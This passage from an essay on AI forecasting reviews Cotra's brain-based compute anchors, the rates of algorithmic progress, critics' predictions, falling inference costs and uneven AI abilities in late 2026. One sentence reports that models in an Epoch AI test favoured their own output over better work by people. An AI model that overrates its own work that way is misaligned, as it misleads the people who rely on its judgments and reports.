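The growth rate matters a lot because the forecasts involve such large increases in compute. Increasing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year but only 12 at 10.7-fold. Davidson's version, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, had a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, Crox got 2030.

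The corrected date is still a forecast. Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's model partly by whether that date agrees with what well-informed people now expect, and they could all be wrong. The growth rates are measurements, so the evidence that she underestimated algorithmic progress is much stronger than the evidence that AI will arrive in 2030.

### Whether the anchor or its critics were right

Astral Codex Ten comes close to concluding that the brain was a good benchmark and that only one other number was wrong. It notes that the model's result barely changes if one keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. But it also says the anchors may have averaged out to a sensible number by luck.

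The record does little to settle which, because the forecast date isn't very sensitive to the anchor. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only three years. A forecaster could therefore have started from a poor estimate of the brain and still got a reasonable date, provided the growth rates were right. Those rates come from studying chips, budgets and AI research, so a successful forecast would be only weak evidence about brains.

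One of the anchors can already be checked. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have also improved threefold a year for six years, that run is equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, more than the 10^30 that Cotra gave for a horizon of minutes. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so that figure was probably too low. The next anchor, 10^33 FLOP, is a little over two years away at 10.7-fold growth a year. These estimates assume that algorithmic gains multiply from year to year, which the chess results give some reason to doubt.

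Yudkowsky correctly identified the weakest part of Cotra's forecast. He said nobody could graph the computing required at each level of knowledge, and that is where she made her largest error. He was also right that her dates were too late. But he expected researchers to succeed by finding a different approach, and according to Astral Codex Ten, no change that large has happened. Karnofsky had doubted that a new approach would dominate by 2040, because neural networks had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

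Some of Yudkowsky's more specific guesses can be checked too. Speaking through Eliezer, he suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since gone much further, but they also changed the training, notably by rewarding models for solving problems through long chains of reasoning. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to need less computation. He gave mixture of experts as an example of how this might happen, though he doubted that it would lead anywhere. His general expectation has held up better than that doubt. Mixture of experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each token, is now common. DeepSeek V3, from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token.

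Other critics identified the problem more precisely. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and noted that Cotra admitted spending the least time on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, argued that she should have treated such rates of progress as uncertain instead of using single values. With a realistic range, she would probably have given AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2031.

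### The falling price of a given ability

Algorithmic progress also affects the cost of running a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

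Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves a tenfold improvement to explain. Some of that may come from fuller use of the chips or lower profit margins, but much of it has to come from models that need fewer operations for an equally good answer. Benchmark scores can exaggerate the improvement, because developers may train small models on similar questions or on the answers of larger models. Even so, a given ability does not require a fixed amount of computing, and R falls from year to year while F stays the same.

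This makes the 20-watt analogy stronger than it first appeared. Watts are a poor benchmark because the work a machine can do with each watt keeps changing. ENIAC did about 5,000 additions a second on 150 kilowatts, or one for every 30 joules. An H100 does about 2.9 trillion operations per joule at full speed. Operations per joule therefore grew about 1.5-fold a year over more than seventy years. The training compute needed for a given level of ability has recently been falling threefold a year, so training compute has been an even less stable unit than energy.

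A forecaster can allow for a changing unit, as Cotra tried to do, if the rate of change is known. But then the day when hardware reaches F has no special importance, because engineers may need far more than F when they first achieve something and far less a few years later.

### Ahead of people and behind them

Comparing R with F also assumes that machines will match people at some particular time. In late 2026 machines are far ahead at some intellectual work and behind at other work that looks easier.

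On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

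The same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graders marking by hand gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also favoured their own output over better work by people.

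The kind of feedback available probably explains part of this. A proof checker can identify exactly which step of a model's proof fails, on every attempt, but no program can reliably judge whether a report has found the point that matters. The estimate of the brain's computing power could not have predicted the order of these achievements, because a mathematician who works on the Riemann hypothesis and an analyst who writes a good report have brains of about equal power.

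Moravec's 1988 forecast came closer, because he expected machines to far surpass people at reasoning while only catching up in sight and movement. He based this on how long natural selection had worked on each ability. That difference in time doesn't explain the gap between proofs and reports, though, since both are recent inventions.

### Where forecasters still use the brain figure

Economic models still use the brain figure despite this record. AI Futures Project says Davidson's model and *GATE* (2025) both used Cotra's method to estimate the training requirement for AGI, then added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. *GATE* also uses the brain to estimate how much computation AI will need to run, with a minimum of 10^24 FLOP a year for the hardest tasks.

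An error in the computing power needed to run an AI has a larger effect than an error in the training requirement. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, developers need only about two more years to meet a training requirement that is 100 times higher. But the number of AI workers that a given stock of chips can support is inversely proportional to the computing power each one needs. *GATE*'s minimum is about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s per AI worker, or 16 H100 chips working at full speed. *GATE* allows for this figure to be 100 times higher or lower, so each worker could need 1,600 chips, or one chip could support six workers. That difference would determine whether AI labour is scarce or plentiful when it arrives, and the falling costs reported by Epoch AI suggest that no single figure would stay right for long.
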